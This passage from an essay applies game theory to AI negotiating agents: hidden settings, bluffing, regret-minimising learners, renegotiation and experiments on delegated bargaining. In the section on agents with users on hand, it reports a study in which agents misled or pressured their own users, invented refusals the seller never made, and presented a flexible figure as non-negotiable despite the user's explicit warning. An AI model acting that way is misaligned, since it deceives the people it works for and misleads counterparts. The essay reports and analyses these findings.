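A model's habit may work like the commission if users can't remove it. If buyers know that a marketplace runs all its sellers' agents on a model that rarely concedes, they may make better offers without seeing anyone's instructions. The sellers then benefit from a trait they didn't choose and can't switch off. An agent that followed every private instruction perfectly would give its user more control, but buyers could infer less about how it would bargain, so its hidden toughness could be less credible.

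### Could a principal prove its settings?

A seller could paste the agent's instructions into the first message, but the buyer would still not know whether the agent runs on those instructions, whether another instruction overrides them, or whether the seller will change them later. To be convinced, the buyer would probably need access to the running agent or confirmation from a third party that both sides trust.

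Game theorists have studied what would happen if such proof existed. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) considers agents that can make their commitments depend on each other's and can reveal private information only if certain conditions are met. It identifies cases where this leads to efficient outcomes without a mediator, including some where unconditional disclosure would not achieve full cooperation. In the price example, a seller would want such conditions because simply proving that the limit is 0 gives the buyer a reason to offer 1.

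Complete transparency can lead to a contradiction when rules refer to each other. Suppose the buyer's rule is to offer exactly the seller's limit, and the seller's rule is to set a limit one point above the buyer's offer. No pair of numbers satisfies both rules. In *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts*, Wärneryd (2014) notes that the set of perfectly observable rules is not well defined, and lets each player see only which class the other's rule belongs to.

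Partial proof of this kind could be enough for a tough seller, and sometimes better than full proof. Suppose a platform certifies only that an agent's limit is between 30 and 50, and the buyer considers every number in that range equally likely. An offer of 40 succeeds half the time and is worth 30 to the buyer on average. An offer of 50 always succeeds and is worth 50. The buyer therefore offers 50, even to a seller whose limit is 30. The certificate must be trustworthy, though, and a platform that earns a fee on each closed deal may have an incentive to mislead buyers. It could certify a tough limit for an agent that would actually accept 1, which would please the seller without losing any deals.

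### What an unprovable claim is worth

Without proof, any seller can say "my agent won't go below 40". A seller with a faithful limit gains as much from being believed as a seller with a real limit of 40, so both will say it, and the buyer learns nothing from the claim. The buyer has to rely on an estimate of how many sellers really have limits of 40. If the share is more than about 39 per cent, the buyer offers 40 to everyone, including the bluffers, and if it is lower, the buyer offers everyone 1.

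Whichever offer the buyer makes, bluffing is at least as good for the seller as being truly tough. If the buyer offers 40, both kinds of seller get 40. If the buyer offers 1, the bluffer accepts it and the tough seller gets nothing. In a single negotiation with no chance of discovery, a sensible seller would therefore talk tough but set a faithful limit. As more sellers do this, the share of tough-talking sellers whose limits are really tough falls below 39 per cent, and the buyer does better by offering 1.

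This would reverse if sellers could prove their limits easily and reliably. Sellers with real limits of 40 would prove them, and buyers would treat an unproven claim as a bluff and offer 1. Bluffers would then do best to adopt a real limit and prove it too. Making AI settings verifiable could therefore strengthen the incentive to choose aggressive settings in the one-offer game, unless buyers could commit themselves first or the proof also covered the buyer's side.

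A bluff can also fail because AI agents sometimes leak what they know, as GPT-5.5 did with a user's budget. An agent told to claim a floor of 40 but accept 1 might reveal that it would accept 1, while an agent given only the number 40 has nothing lower to reveal.

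## Can the other side learn the settings from the agent's behaviour?

A buyer who cannot read the seller's instructions still sees every offer and refusal they produce. In a single meeting, the buyer sees these too late to change an offer already made. But many firms deal with each other every week. Koçkesen and Ok's argument that hidden delegation changes nothing in a game with one Nash equilibrium assumes that delegates don't learn from past meetings. If delegates meet repeatedly and adjust to each other, a hidden setting can change what the other side does.

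### Agents that learn by minimising regret

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) models this situation. Its typical case is online advertising, where an advertiser enters a few numbers on a website and the site's software then bids in a long series of auctions.

1. Each user reports a private number to their own agent, such as what it costs to make a product. The report may be false.
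2. The agents play the same game against each other over and over. After each round, every agent sees what the others did. It tries to earn as much as possible for its user, going by the reported number.
3. Each user ends up with the average result over all rounds, measured by the true number.

The reports are settings, so choosing them is a game between principals.

The agents learn by minimising regret. An agent's regret is the difference between what it has earned so far and what it would have earned by repeating its single best action in every round, if the other agents had still done exactly what they did. In symbols, after *T* rounds,

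regret = max over *a* of Σ *u*(*a*, *o*ₜ) − Σ *u*(*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ),

where *a*ₜ is the agent's action in round *t*, *o*ₜ is what the others did, and *u* is the payoff according to the reported number. A regret-minimising agent's regret per round shrinks toward zero as the rounds go on. Such an agent does not plan ahead. It never punishes another agent or gives ground now to get a better response later.

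When all the agents learn this way, their play approaches a pattern in which none of them would have done better by sticking to one action throughout. Some games have several such patterns, and the agents can then keep moving between them indefinitely. Kolumbus and Nisan chose games where long-run play settles on one pattern, the Nash equilibrium for the reported numbers, so they could work out what each user gets from any pair of reports.

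### Two firms and a false cost

In one of their games, two firms each decide how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit really costs 1/2 to make. If a firm reports a cost of *x* and its rival reports *y*, the firm's agent settles on an output of (1 + *y* − 2*x*)/3, as long as both firms produce something.

| Firm's report | Rival's report | Firm's output | Rival's output | Price | Firm's profit | Rival's profit |
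|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (honest) | 1/2 (honest) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| 3/8 | 1/2 (honest) | 1/4 | 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

A firm that reports 3/8 has an agent that treats units as cheaper than they are and so produces too much. This would hurt the firm if the rival kept its output the same. But the extra output lowers the price, and the rival's agent learns that it now earns more by producing less. It cuts its output from 1/6 to 1/8, and the firm's profit rises from 1/36 to 1/32. The rival's agent never learns the reported cost, because it only needs to react to the output.

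A user still has this incentive when the agent has low regret. With the rival producing 1/8, an agent given the true cost would cut the firm's output to 3/16 and raise its profit from 0.031 to 0.035, but only until the rival's agent responded by raising output again. Dube's result that nobody gains by misleading a loyal agent takes the other side's behaviour as given, so it does not apply here.

The firm can gain by understating its cost even if it doesn't find the ideal report. Against an honest rival, any reported cost between 1/4 and 1/2 earns more than reporting truthfully. A report below 1/4 earns less, and a firm that reports 0 drives the price down to its true cost and earns nothing.

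The rival has the same incentive. When both firms report 2/5, neither can gain by changing its report, but each earns 28 per cent less than if both had been honest. Their customers pay 3/5 instead of 2/3. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in two-firm games of this type, strategic reporting never raises the price. It also never raises either firm's profit if both firms stay in business.

A firm with much lower costs than its rival can raise its profit by pushing the rival out of the market. Suppose its unit cost is 0.25 and the rival's is 0.55. With honest reports, the firm produces 0.35 units and earns a profit of 0.1225. If it instead reports a cost of 0.10, its agent produces 0.45 units and the price falls to 0.55, the rival's unit cost. The rival's agent stops producing, and the firm's profit rises to 0.135.

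Honest reporting is an equilibrium only if at least one firm would produce nothing under honest reports, or if both costs are zero and neither firm can report anything lower.

### A hidden setting in a single meeting

The result reverses if the agents meet only once. In a calculation that is not in the paper, the rival expects an ordinary competitor and produces 1/6. The agent, told that units cost 3/8, chooses its best output at that cost, 11/48. The firm earns about 0.024, less than the 1/36 (about 0.028) it would have earned by telling the agent the true cost.

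The next table continues this calculation over several trading periods. For simplicity, the agents take turns revising their output, each picking the best response to the other's latest output.

| Period | Firm's output | Rival's output | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the false report | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.0278 |
| 1: firm's agent revises | 0.229 | 0.167 | 0.0239 |
| 2: rival's agent revises | 0.229 | 0.135 | 0.0310 |
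| 3: firm's agent revises | 0.245 | 0.135 | 0.0293 |
| 4: rival's agent revises | 0.245 | 0.128 | 0.0312 |
| Long run | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.0313 |

After two periods the firm has earned slightly less in total than an honest firm would have, but after three it has earned more. Real learning algorithms are much slower than these idealised agents. Kolumbus and Nisan ran one of their simulations for 50,000 rounds. That is no obstacle in online advertising, but two firms that renew a contract once a year will never reach that number.

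### Misreports that help both users, or neither

In another of their games, false reports leave both users better off. Call the users Ann and Ben. Ann's agent plays Up or Down and Ben's plays Left or Right. Ann's payoffs are as follows:

| | Ben plays Left | Ben plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays Up | 1 | 3 |
| Ann plays Down | 2 | 4 |

Ann earns 1 more from Down than from Up, whatever Ben does. Ben prefers Left if Ann plays Down, and Right if she plays Up. If both users are honest, Ann's agent learns to play Down and Ben's learns to play Left, so Ann gets 2.

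Now suppose Ann tells her agent that Up always gives her more. Her agent plays Up every time, so Ben's agent learns to play Right. Ann gets 3 and Ben gets 4, both more than before. In the paper's version, each user can misstate only one number, but their best reports still bring them as close as they like to 3 and 4. Ann has made a commitment like the ones Schelling described, except that Ben doesn't have to see, understand or believe it.

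Sometimes false reports cancel out. In a variant of matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, honest users get 1/5 and 1/3. Either could gain by misreporting if the other stayed honest. When both choose their best reports, they again get 1/5 and 1/3.

In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, people who bid for themselves do best by bidding honestly. But in their companion paper, *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan show that people who use learning agents can gain by lying to those agents about what the item is worth to them.

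In a simulation of two agents whose users reported values of 1 and 0.5, the agent with the higher value won almost every auction but paid about 0.27 on average, not 0.5. The losing agent gets nothing from any losing bid, so it has no reason to learn to bid the full 0.5. If a user values the item at 0.4 and faces a rival who values it at 0.5, an honest report loses every time. A report of 1 wins almost every time at a price of about 0.27, for a gain of about 0.13 per auction.

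In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, Kolumbus and Nisan found that users do best to be honest with their agents. The agent whose user values the item more learns to bid just enough to win, which is about what the item is worth to the other user, so users face the same incentives as bidders in a second-price auction. The proof covers a large class of learning algorithms but assumes that the bidding eventually settles. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) adds that if learning agents can pay each other in a second-price auction, the one with the higher value may be able to steer the others toward a result that suits it even better.

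### Does this carry over to language models?

Kolumbus and Nisan's agents are algorithms that choose numbers, not language models. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) gives one reason to expect similar behaviour from language models. It found that their regret often grew more slowly than the number of rounds, including in repeated games. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models through the Lens* (2025) matched models against 240 classic strategies in a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. The models detected a change in an opponent's strategy within a few rounds and adjusted their own, but they coped worse than people when the environment itself changed.

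Unlike a regret-minimising agent, a language model negotiating for a supplier might recognise an aggressive customer and punish it with higher prices. The false report that earned 1/32 in the two-firm game could then be a mistake. But a language model can learn from earlier negotiations only if its operator saves the records and supplies them.

In the one-offer game, whether a tough limit helps the seller depends on how many times the two sides meet. Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent play every day, and the seller's hidden limit is again 40. The buyer's agent first offers 1 and adds 1 after each refusal, so the seller's agent refuses 39 offers and accepts 40 on day 40. A faithful seller who accepted 1 every day would have earned the same 40 by then. From day 41, the tough seller earns 40 a day and the faithful one earns 1. If the two sides deal for only 30 days, the tough seller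 earns nothing and the faithful one earns 30.

Repeated negotiation also exposes bluffs. If a seller claims a limit of 40 but would take 1, the claim stops helping as soon as the buyer's agent tries an offer of 1. In a single negotiation, bluffing was always at least as good as holding a real limit, but a real limit can be worth far more against a buyer that learns.

A seller may make many deals without any buyer learning much. If the seller's agent deals once with each of 1,000 buyers, every buyer meets the limit of 40 for the first time, and a buyer who offers 1 leaves without a deal. This changes if the buyers share information. Suppose all 1,000 use the same company's purchasing agent, and the company adjusts its opening offers based on past results. The company then plays 1,000 rounds against the seller, although each customer plays only one.

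If the counterpart never adapts, like a shop that posts its prices, a tough limit still loses deals and gains nothing, no matter how often the two sides meet.

### What a counterpart can infer within one negotiation

A counterpart can learn over many rounds without working out the agent's settings, but one that can infer them quickly could respond in the first meeting. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of a buyer with a secret budget of $3,000 for health insurance, whose agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The increases shrink from $250 to $100. If each increase were 40 per cent of the one before, the offers would level off at about $3,017.

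To see how well software could do this, Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations by an agent that moves toward its budget according to a fixed formula. Budgets ranged from $2,000 to $8,000. Three kinds of prediction program trained on records of earlier negotiations and then estimated the budgets in new ones. Their estimates were off by no more than 5 per cent of the width of the budget range in 82 to 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 10 per cent for always guessing the average. When the agent added random noise to its offers, mostly in the early rounds, their accuracy fell to between 33 and 40 per cent, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 97 to 90 per cent.

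These results probably overstate how easily the other side could learn a real agent's settings. The experiments used no language model, and the simulated agent's formula ends with an offer of its entire budget. The programs also trained on negotiations that followed the same formula. The paper claims that the noise does not hurt the user's results, but it measures success as the final price divided by the budget, which goes up when a buyer pays more.

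Language models seem to be worse at this than trained programs. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 13 models bargained with a simulated counterpart whose limit, degree of urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) were hidden. After each round, the models reported their beliefs about the counterpart. Over ten rounds, the leading models' beliefs did not become more accurate, and some got worse. Stance was the hardest to judge. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a study of a repeated hide-and-seek game, similarly found clearer evidence that models use information they receive about an opponent than that they infer it from play.

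Unlike Rani's programs, the models in these experiments did not have records of thousands of past deals. A large firm could keep such records and train a program on them, but someone disputing a single refund would have none to learn from.

A counterpart might instead identify the model and predict its bargaining style. Zhang and colleagues found that each model kept the same style against different kinds of counterpart. Some opened with demanding offers and held to them, while others conceded quickly. Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, tested whether models could tell which family of models had written a text, such as a maths solution or a summary. They did best with their own family. They were right about 34 per cent of the time when the writer was released before their training data ended and about 15 per cent when it was released later, compared with 20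 per cent for random guessing among five families. The texts were mostly single replies by models from 2025 or earlier, and a long negotiation would provide more clues.

### Knowing a limit and using it

A counterpart that discovers a seller's limit of 40 helps the seller only if it then offers 40. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* includes a rule-based buyer that, once an agent reveals its limit, offers that amount and refuses to go higher. Such a buyer hurts a seller whose limit is 0, but a seller who has set the limit at 40 wants the buyer to find out and would gain nothing from Rani's random noise.

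Current language models often fail to use the information they have. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), agents told the other side's exact limit got only 28 to 42 per cent of the gains from trade, less than the uninformed agents got. They tended to concede toward the uninformed side's opening demands. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiating over a car were given a ranked list of the other side's priorities. They identified the priorities correctly but did not reliably profit from them, and final agreements followed the first price mentioned much more closely than what the two sides valued.

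These findings suggest that an aggressive setting might work on a language model even in a first meeting, without any learning or inference. A seller's agent with a limit of 40 is likely to open with a high price, and the buyer's agent may be drawn toward it. The buyer's agent would then be responding to the opening price rather than to the seller's inability to give way, so this would not be commitment in Schelling's sense. The seller could get the same effect with a high opening price and a faithful limit, and would lose fewer deals. However, the link between opening and final prices does not prove that the opening price caused the final one.

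### Reading a politician's record

Foreign governments face a similar problem when they study a politician before talks, but they can all study the same public voting record. In Klumpp's model, legislators accept up to twice the change they want, so one who has voted for a move of 13 and against a move of 15 must want a move between 6.5 and 7.5. An AI agent that has accepted 41 and refused 39 reveals its limit just as clearly, but often only to the buyers who made those offers.

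A politician's record also helps predict their behaviour in the next negotiation, because the same person will be there, whereas an AI agent may have a different limit or model by then.

In another respect, an AI agent is much easier to study than a trade minister, because the other side can often practise on a copy of it. Many models are available to any paying customer, so a buyer who knows which one the seller uses can negotiate with it hundreds of times with different limits and see how it behaves. A buyer could also pose as several customers to test the seller's actual agent, although a seller who notices could refuse to deal.

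Principals can also see more of what an AI delegate does. Voters rarely learn what their representative offered in private, and must judge from the result and the representative's account of it. A seller can read every message the agent sent, and can see whether the buyer's offers are rising as the agent refuses them, say to 39, which means the limit is starting to work, or staying at 30.

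## Does being able to change the settings at any time weaken a tough stance?

A trade minister with three years left in office will probably still be there next month, and the other side plans accordingly. Schelling's purchasing agent could hold firm because the board could not meet again for several months. But a seller who has told an AI agent to refuse anything below 70 can change that number from a phone at any moment, even while the buyer's agent is writing its reply.

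### Waiting for the other side to reset

In the price example, suppose the seller has set a limit of 70 and the buyer a limit of 60, so the agents cannot agree. The buyer can raise their limit to 70, pay 70 and gain 30. If the buyer waits instead and the seller goes back to the faithful limit of 0, the price falls halfway between 0 and 60, at 30, and the buyer gains 70. If the alternative to a reset is no deal, waiting is better on average when the chance of a reset is above 30/70, or about 43 per cent.

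A seller who knows that the buyer's limit is 60 has no reason to drop to 0. The less the seller would give up by changing the settings, the more likely that change has to be before the buyer should wait for it.

| Seller's new limit | Price | Buyer's gain | Chance of the change that makes waiting pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 70 | above 43% |
| 40 | 50 | 50 | above 60% |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | above 75% |

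These thresholds are too high if the buyer can wait and still give in later. Suppose a day's delay costs each side a tenth of what it gets, and the buyer can raise the limit to 70 tomorrow if nothing has changed. Waiting a day is then better than giving in now if the chance of a full reset is above 1 in 12, or if the chance that the seller comes down to 60 is above 1 in 3. The seller loses more from the same delay, so waiting is better than coming down to 60 now only if the chance that the buyer comes up to 70 is above 2 in 3.

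A buyer loses more by waiting when the negotiator is elected. Suppose a deal loses a fifth of its value each year, and the next election is equally likely to keep a hard-liner with a limit of 70 or to replace them with someone faithful. After the election, the buyer would either give in to the hard-liner and get 30 or get 70 from the replacement, for an average of 50. Waiting is better than taking 30 now only if the election is less than about 2.3 years away. The hard-liner's limit therefore works for about the first 1.7 years of a four-year term, after which the buyer does better to stall. A user who might rewrite an AI delegate's prompt the same day gets even less protection.

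### When both sides can revise freely

In the one-offer game, the buyer would offer 40 to an agent certain to refuse anything less. But suppose the seller sees each offer and can change the agent's limit before the agent answers. If the buyer offers 1, the seller can refuse and get nothing, or lower the limit and get 1. The buyer knows the seller will lower the limit, so the buyer offers 1, as it would if the seller answered in person.

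Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009) state the general principle in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*. A tough contract changes the outcome only by making someone act against their own interest at a point the other side would rather avoid. If the talks reach that point, both parties to the contract can gain by replacing it. If nothing hinders renegotiation, the only possible outcomes are subgame perfect, meaning each player acts sensibly at every stage, including stages that are never reached.

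The same reasoning applies when two agents settle halfway between their limits. If both principals can revise at will, a limit of 70 is only an opening position, and the principals are haggling with each other through software. Two equally patient principals who know how much the other values the item would settle near 50. If they don't know, they may still lose some deals, as people do when they haggle in person.

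### What it costs to undo a commitment

Changing a delegate's orders usually takes time or money. *Delegated bargaining and renegotiation* (Bester and Sákovics, 2001) considers a seller who can bargain with a buyer directly or through an intermediary. The intermediary can interrupt the talks to renegotiate the contract with the seller, which takes time. The paper shows that this delay preserves part of the commitment, and that the seller always gains from delegating if the players are patient enough. *Delegated bargaining and competition* (Gabrielsen and Roth, 2004) summarises the result as showing that the benefit remains as long as renegotiation has some positive cost.

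An invented version of the one-offer game shows how the cost limits the toughness. Suppose changing the limit costs the seller 10.

- **With a limit of 10**, an offer of 1 would leave the seller worse off after paying for the change, so the seller would let the agent refuse. The buyer knows this and offers 10.
- **With a limit of 40**, the buyer offers 11. The agent refuses, the seller pays 10 to change the limit and accepts, and ends up with 1.

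A limit can hold only if it is not much higher than the cost of changing it. Here the best limit is 11. If that cost falls to almost nothing, so does the toughest limit that works. Rewriting a line of instructions costs almost nothing, but the seller still has to notice the offer and decide what to do. That takes real effort for someone selling a bicycle while at work, but little for a firm with staff watching the talks.

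Bester and Sákovics also find that the gains from delegation are smaller in markets where searching for a trading partner is more efficient. If AI agents make searching more efficient as well, both changes reduce what a tough delegate can earn.

### Someone who has to agree to the change

Commitment can also survive when changing it requires the consent of someone who cannot see why the change is needed. Gerratana and Koçkesen illustrate this with a game in which a player receives either a low offer, worth 1 to her, or a high one, worth 3. Refusing the low offer gets her nothing. Before the game, she signs a contract with an outsider. In one contract that fits their example, she pays the outsider 0.50 if she accepts an offer, and the outsider pays her 0.50 if she refuses.

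If she gets the low offer, she ends up with 0.50 whether she accepts or refuses, so she has no reason to give in. A proposer who expects a contract like this makes the high offer, and she keeps 2.50 instead of the 1 she would have had without a contract.

Suppose the proposer makes the low offer of 1 anyway. The responder and the outsider could both gain by changing the contract so that she accepts and pays the outsider only 0.20. She would keep 0.80 instead of 0.50, and the outsider would earn 0.20 instead of losing 0.50. But the outsider sees only whether she accepts, not the offer, and a responder who had received the high offer could ask for the same change to save 0.30. An outsider who suspects this rejects the change, and the responder refuses the low offer.

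The protection fails in another of their examples, in which one person chooses between two events and the other then decides which to attend. The second person wants to threaten to attend her favourite whatever the first one chooses, so she signs a contract with the outsider that commits her to this. If he picks the other event, she would gain 1 by joining him, so she offers the outsider an extra 0.50 to release her. The outsider's original fee is the same whatever the first person does, so the extra 0.50 is always a gain. The outsider therefore agrees, and the threat is not credible.

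Private information can protect a commitment in other ways. Gerratana and Koçkesen describe a 1988 model by Dewatripont in which a firm signs a contract with a labour union before a rival decides whether to enter its market. The union can offer new terms after the entry decision, but the contract can still keep the rival out because by then the firm knows something the union does not. In *Commitment without reputation* (2015), Gerratana and Koçkesen find that if the other side can see the contract, the player who moves second gets the best result that any renegotiation-proof strategy allows.

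Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, examine what publicly announcing a contract achieves when the parties can secretly rewrite it afterwards. In their model, two principals each have an agent with private information, and the agents play against each other. According to Gerratana and Koçkesen's summary, the announcement can still influence the other side, depending on whether one side's aggression makes its rival more or less aggressive and whether one side's actions help or hurt the other. Katz argued that hidden contracts fail to bind a delegate under certain conditions, but he thought real contracts typically don't meet those conditions. He considered renegotiation only briefly.

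Applying these models to AI agents is an inference, but it mostly suggests that being able to change the settings weakens a tough stance. A labour union or a salesperson with a signed contract can refuse new terms, whereas an AI agent cannot refuse when its user types a new number. If the user can also see the talks, no one has to rely on an account of them that might be false.

A user who doesn't follow the talks is closer to that position. If the agent reports that the buyer won't go above 30 and asks for permission to accept, the user has only the agent's word for it. A user who distrusts the agent may refuse, and the limit then holds for the same reason the outsider's contract does.

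### Taking over from a delegate

A principal can dismiss a delegate or take over the talks instead of changing the delegate's orders. Kosterina (2021), in *Delegated Bargaining*, models a principal who makes this choice in every period. An opponent, such as a more powerful country, makes all the offers and always knows whether it faces the principal or the delegate. The delegate, unlike the principal, knows what the agreement would cost to carry out. The delegate gets credit for a deal only if the delegate makes it.

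Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement is worth 100 and the delegate's cost could be anything up to 60. If the principal could promise to use the delegate forever, the opponent would offer 60 immediately. Low offers would achieve nothing, because the opponent would infer a higher cost from each refusal and offer more, and a delegate with a low cost would foresee this and wait.

But the principal cannot make that promise. After enough refusals, the remaining possible costs are so high that the principal prefers to take over. The opponent expects this and never offers as much as 60, which makes delegation even less attractive. Kosterina proves that a principal who decides afresh in each period always gains less from using a delegate than one who could commit to it permanently.

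Some equilibria in this model involve long delays. After a first offer that only low-cost delegates accept, the opponent raises its offers slowly, because it is no worse off waiting for a chance to deal with the principal directly. The buyer who waits for a reset does much the same. Any benefit from the delegate comes at the beginning, so the principal gains nothing from having sent one when talks drag on. The opponent also does better when the delegate's interests are closer to the principal's, which is another reason for the principal to send a delegate whose interests differ from its own.

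Kosterina uses the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme as an example. At first the negotiators' preferences were close to the Supreme Leader's, and the talks made little progress. In 2013 the less extreme Hassan Rouhani became president, appointed Javad Zarif as foreign minister and took charge of the negotiations, and the parties signed a deal in 2015. In the model, a delegate who is keener to agree can remove the equilibrium in which agreement is delayed. The events fit this, but a single case cannot show that the change of negotiators caused the deal, since much else changed over those years.

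Most AI agents also lack the advantage that makes Kosterina's delegate useful, because the user normally knows the cost of a deal better than the agent does. Kosterina's model fits better when a firm connects its agent to production and delivery records that the agent's manager has not read. That manager may be tempted to step in after a week of refusals, and a supplier who expects this has a reason to stall until then.

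### Quick replies to toughness and to moderation

The buyer can rewrite a prompt as easily as the seller can. If the seller goes from 0 to 40, a buyer who notices during the talks can go from 100 to 60 within minutes, and the seller loses the 20 points it had gained from the move.

Speed matters more when the two sides deal repeatedly. Suppose two firms trade every day, and each gains 50 a day if both are faithful. If they use limits of 40 and 60 instead, the price is still 50, but if three talks in ten fail because one side misjudges the other, each gains an average of 35 a day. A seller who turns tough alone gains an extra 20 a day until the buyer responds.

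- **If the buyer can respond the next day**, the seller gains 20 once and then loses 15 a day. Two days of mutual toughness wipe out the gain.
- **If both sides' negotiators serve for 100 trading days**, the seller gains 2,000 before the buyer can respond. It takes 134 days of mutual toughness to lose it again.

Moderation can also be rewarded sooner. A seller who returns to a limit of 0 today may see the buyer return to 100 tomorrow, whereas a country that elects a milder leader may wait years for its neighbour to do the same. But each side has to recognise the other's change, and when settings are hidden, it must infer the change from offers and refusals. The two users may also keep responding to toughness by getting tougher, which can take them from a price of 50 to an impasse in an afternoon.

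Being able to revise contracts can help rivals cooperate if they can see each other's contracts. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* considers two firms whose managers choose output and whose owners can renegotiate the managers' contracts before everyone learns the final terms. The owners can then sustain any market equilibrium in which they earn at least as much as under ordinary strategic delegation, including the one that maximises their joint profit. The aggressive contracts serve as the threat if the owners fail to agree.

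In the two-firm example with a true unit cost of 1/2, each firm made a profit of 1/50 when both misreported their costs and 1/36 when both were honest. The joint maximum is 1/32 each, which the firms would reach if both told their agents that units cost 5/8. This moderation would come at the expense of their customers, who would pay 3/4 instead of 3/5.

### Agents with their users on hand

The theory suggests that a reachable user is a weakness, because the other side can hold out until the user gives in. But *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents bargained harder, on average, when a user was available.

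They ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games, including selling a used car, splitting $100 and dividing camping supplies, with eight models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In each negotiation, both sides used the same model. In one condition, each agent read its user's preferences in its prompt and then worked alone. In the other, one side had a user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, who knew those preferences. The agent had to learn them by asking, could consult the user privately during the talks, and needed the user's consent to close a deal. The user could not read the agents' messages to each other.

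Two further versions kept the user present but limited the user's input. A passive user gave only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you", while an opening-only user answered questions properly before the talks and was passive afterwards.

| | No user | Passive user | Opening-only user | Active user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in payout | baseline | −0.3% | +7.0% | +13.7% |
| Agents that misled or pressured their own user | not possible | 8.6% | 8.8% | 14.3% |
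| Agents that misinformed or improperly pressed the counterpart | 2.6% | 3.7% | 4.1% | 5.5% |

An active user therefore brought gains that the opening instructions alone did not. Agents with active users averaged 5.0 offers instead of 2.9, and conceded in smaller steps in six of the seven games. They also tended to open with more demanding offers, though this varied a lot between games.

Payouts rose mainly in simple contests over money, by 36 per cent in a buyer-seller game and 26 per cent in the split of $100. They did not rise significantly in the two games about dividing several kinds of item, where finding a good trade matters as much as holding out. Claude Sonnet 5's average gain of 1.7 per cent was not significant either.

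Agents with a user were also more likely to present a flexible preference to the other side as a fixed limit, with the share doing so rising from 2.9 to 17.4 per cent. One user told the agent that a figure was an ambitious goal with some room to give, and warned against turning it into a firm limit. The agent then told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable. These false claims of commitment had almost no correlation with payouts (0.08), which fits the earlier reasoning that a claim nobody can check is worth little.

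These results are better evidence about how agents bargain than about whether a flexible user can commit. The other agent could not see the consultations, so the study did not test whether it could gain by stalling until the user gave in. If the talks ran out of turns, both sides got nothing, and a simulated user doesn't get tired or need the money urgently. The researchers also could not explain why agents changed their behaviour. One possibility is that an agent that has to ask how far it may go concedes more slowly than one that has read its user's limit.

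An agent's reports can mislead a user who wants to adjust settings during the talks. About 13 per cent of agents with a user gave that user information that contradicted the talks or left out an important alternative. The rate was 46 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Another AI model judged the transcripts. In one case, an agent urged its user to accept a deal because the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had never said so. A user who relaxes a limit after a report like that is responding to a refusal the seller never made.

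### Making a setting hard to change

A principal who wants the benefits of a fixed term has to create one. A negotiating platform could block users from editing an agent's instructions until the talks end. The user could also be unreachable, like Schelling's board. In some trials, such as Project Deal in 2026, agents already bargain with little human supervision. Being unreachable helps only if the counterpart believes it, and anyone can set up a false out-of-office message.

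A company can require several managers to approve any change to its agent's settings. This may give firms an advantage over individuals, since an airline's refund agent can truthfully say that nobody on duty can raise the maximum refund, while the passenger can change their own agent's limit in seconds.

A forfeit makes revision expensive but still possible. If the seller in the one-offer game loses a deposit of 40 by lowering the limit, a limit of 40 holds. But as with Schelling's bet, the deposit holder might agree to release the money for a small payment. Gerratana and Koçkesen's example suggests choosing a deposit holder who cannot see the offers, because that person would doubt any request for the money back.

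Any of these locks also has to block other routes to a deal. A seller whose agent cannot go below 70 may still be able to email the buyer, or start a second agent with a limit of 0. The buyer also needs proof that the limit will stay in place until the talks end, because a certificate that it was 70 at nine o'clock is of little use if the seller could change it at five past.

A lock also prevents the seller from correcting a mistake. Suppose the buyer's limit is 60, and the seller can either lock their own limit at 70 or settle for 60. Locking gets the seller 70 if the buyer is free to move, but there is no deal if the buyer has locked too. Locking is therefore better only if the chance that the buyer has locked is below 1 in 7. That condition gets harder to meet as locks become common. A seller who can still edit their limit loses only 10 by coming down to 60.

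## Do people set AI negotiators aggressively, and does it pay?

Game theory can predict when an aggressive setting should help, but not how many people would choose one or whether they would benefit in practice. Some experiments have let people instruct AI negotiators and recorded the results. In others, researchers varied the settings themselves to measure how each one affected the results.

### How tough do people make their agents?

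Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market for second-hand goods that the company ran among 69 of its San Francisco employees in December 2025. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers became the agent's standing instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend, and the agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone. The employees later exchanged the real goods.

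Some employees asked for a gentle approach. One wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler" because the other traders were colleagues. Another told the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Claude read all the interviews and judged which employees had asked for aggressive bargaining. The sellers among them had asking prices about $26 higher than other sellers did, in a market where the average item sold for about $20. They may have been bargaining harder, selling better things, or both.

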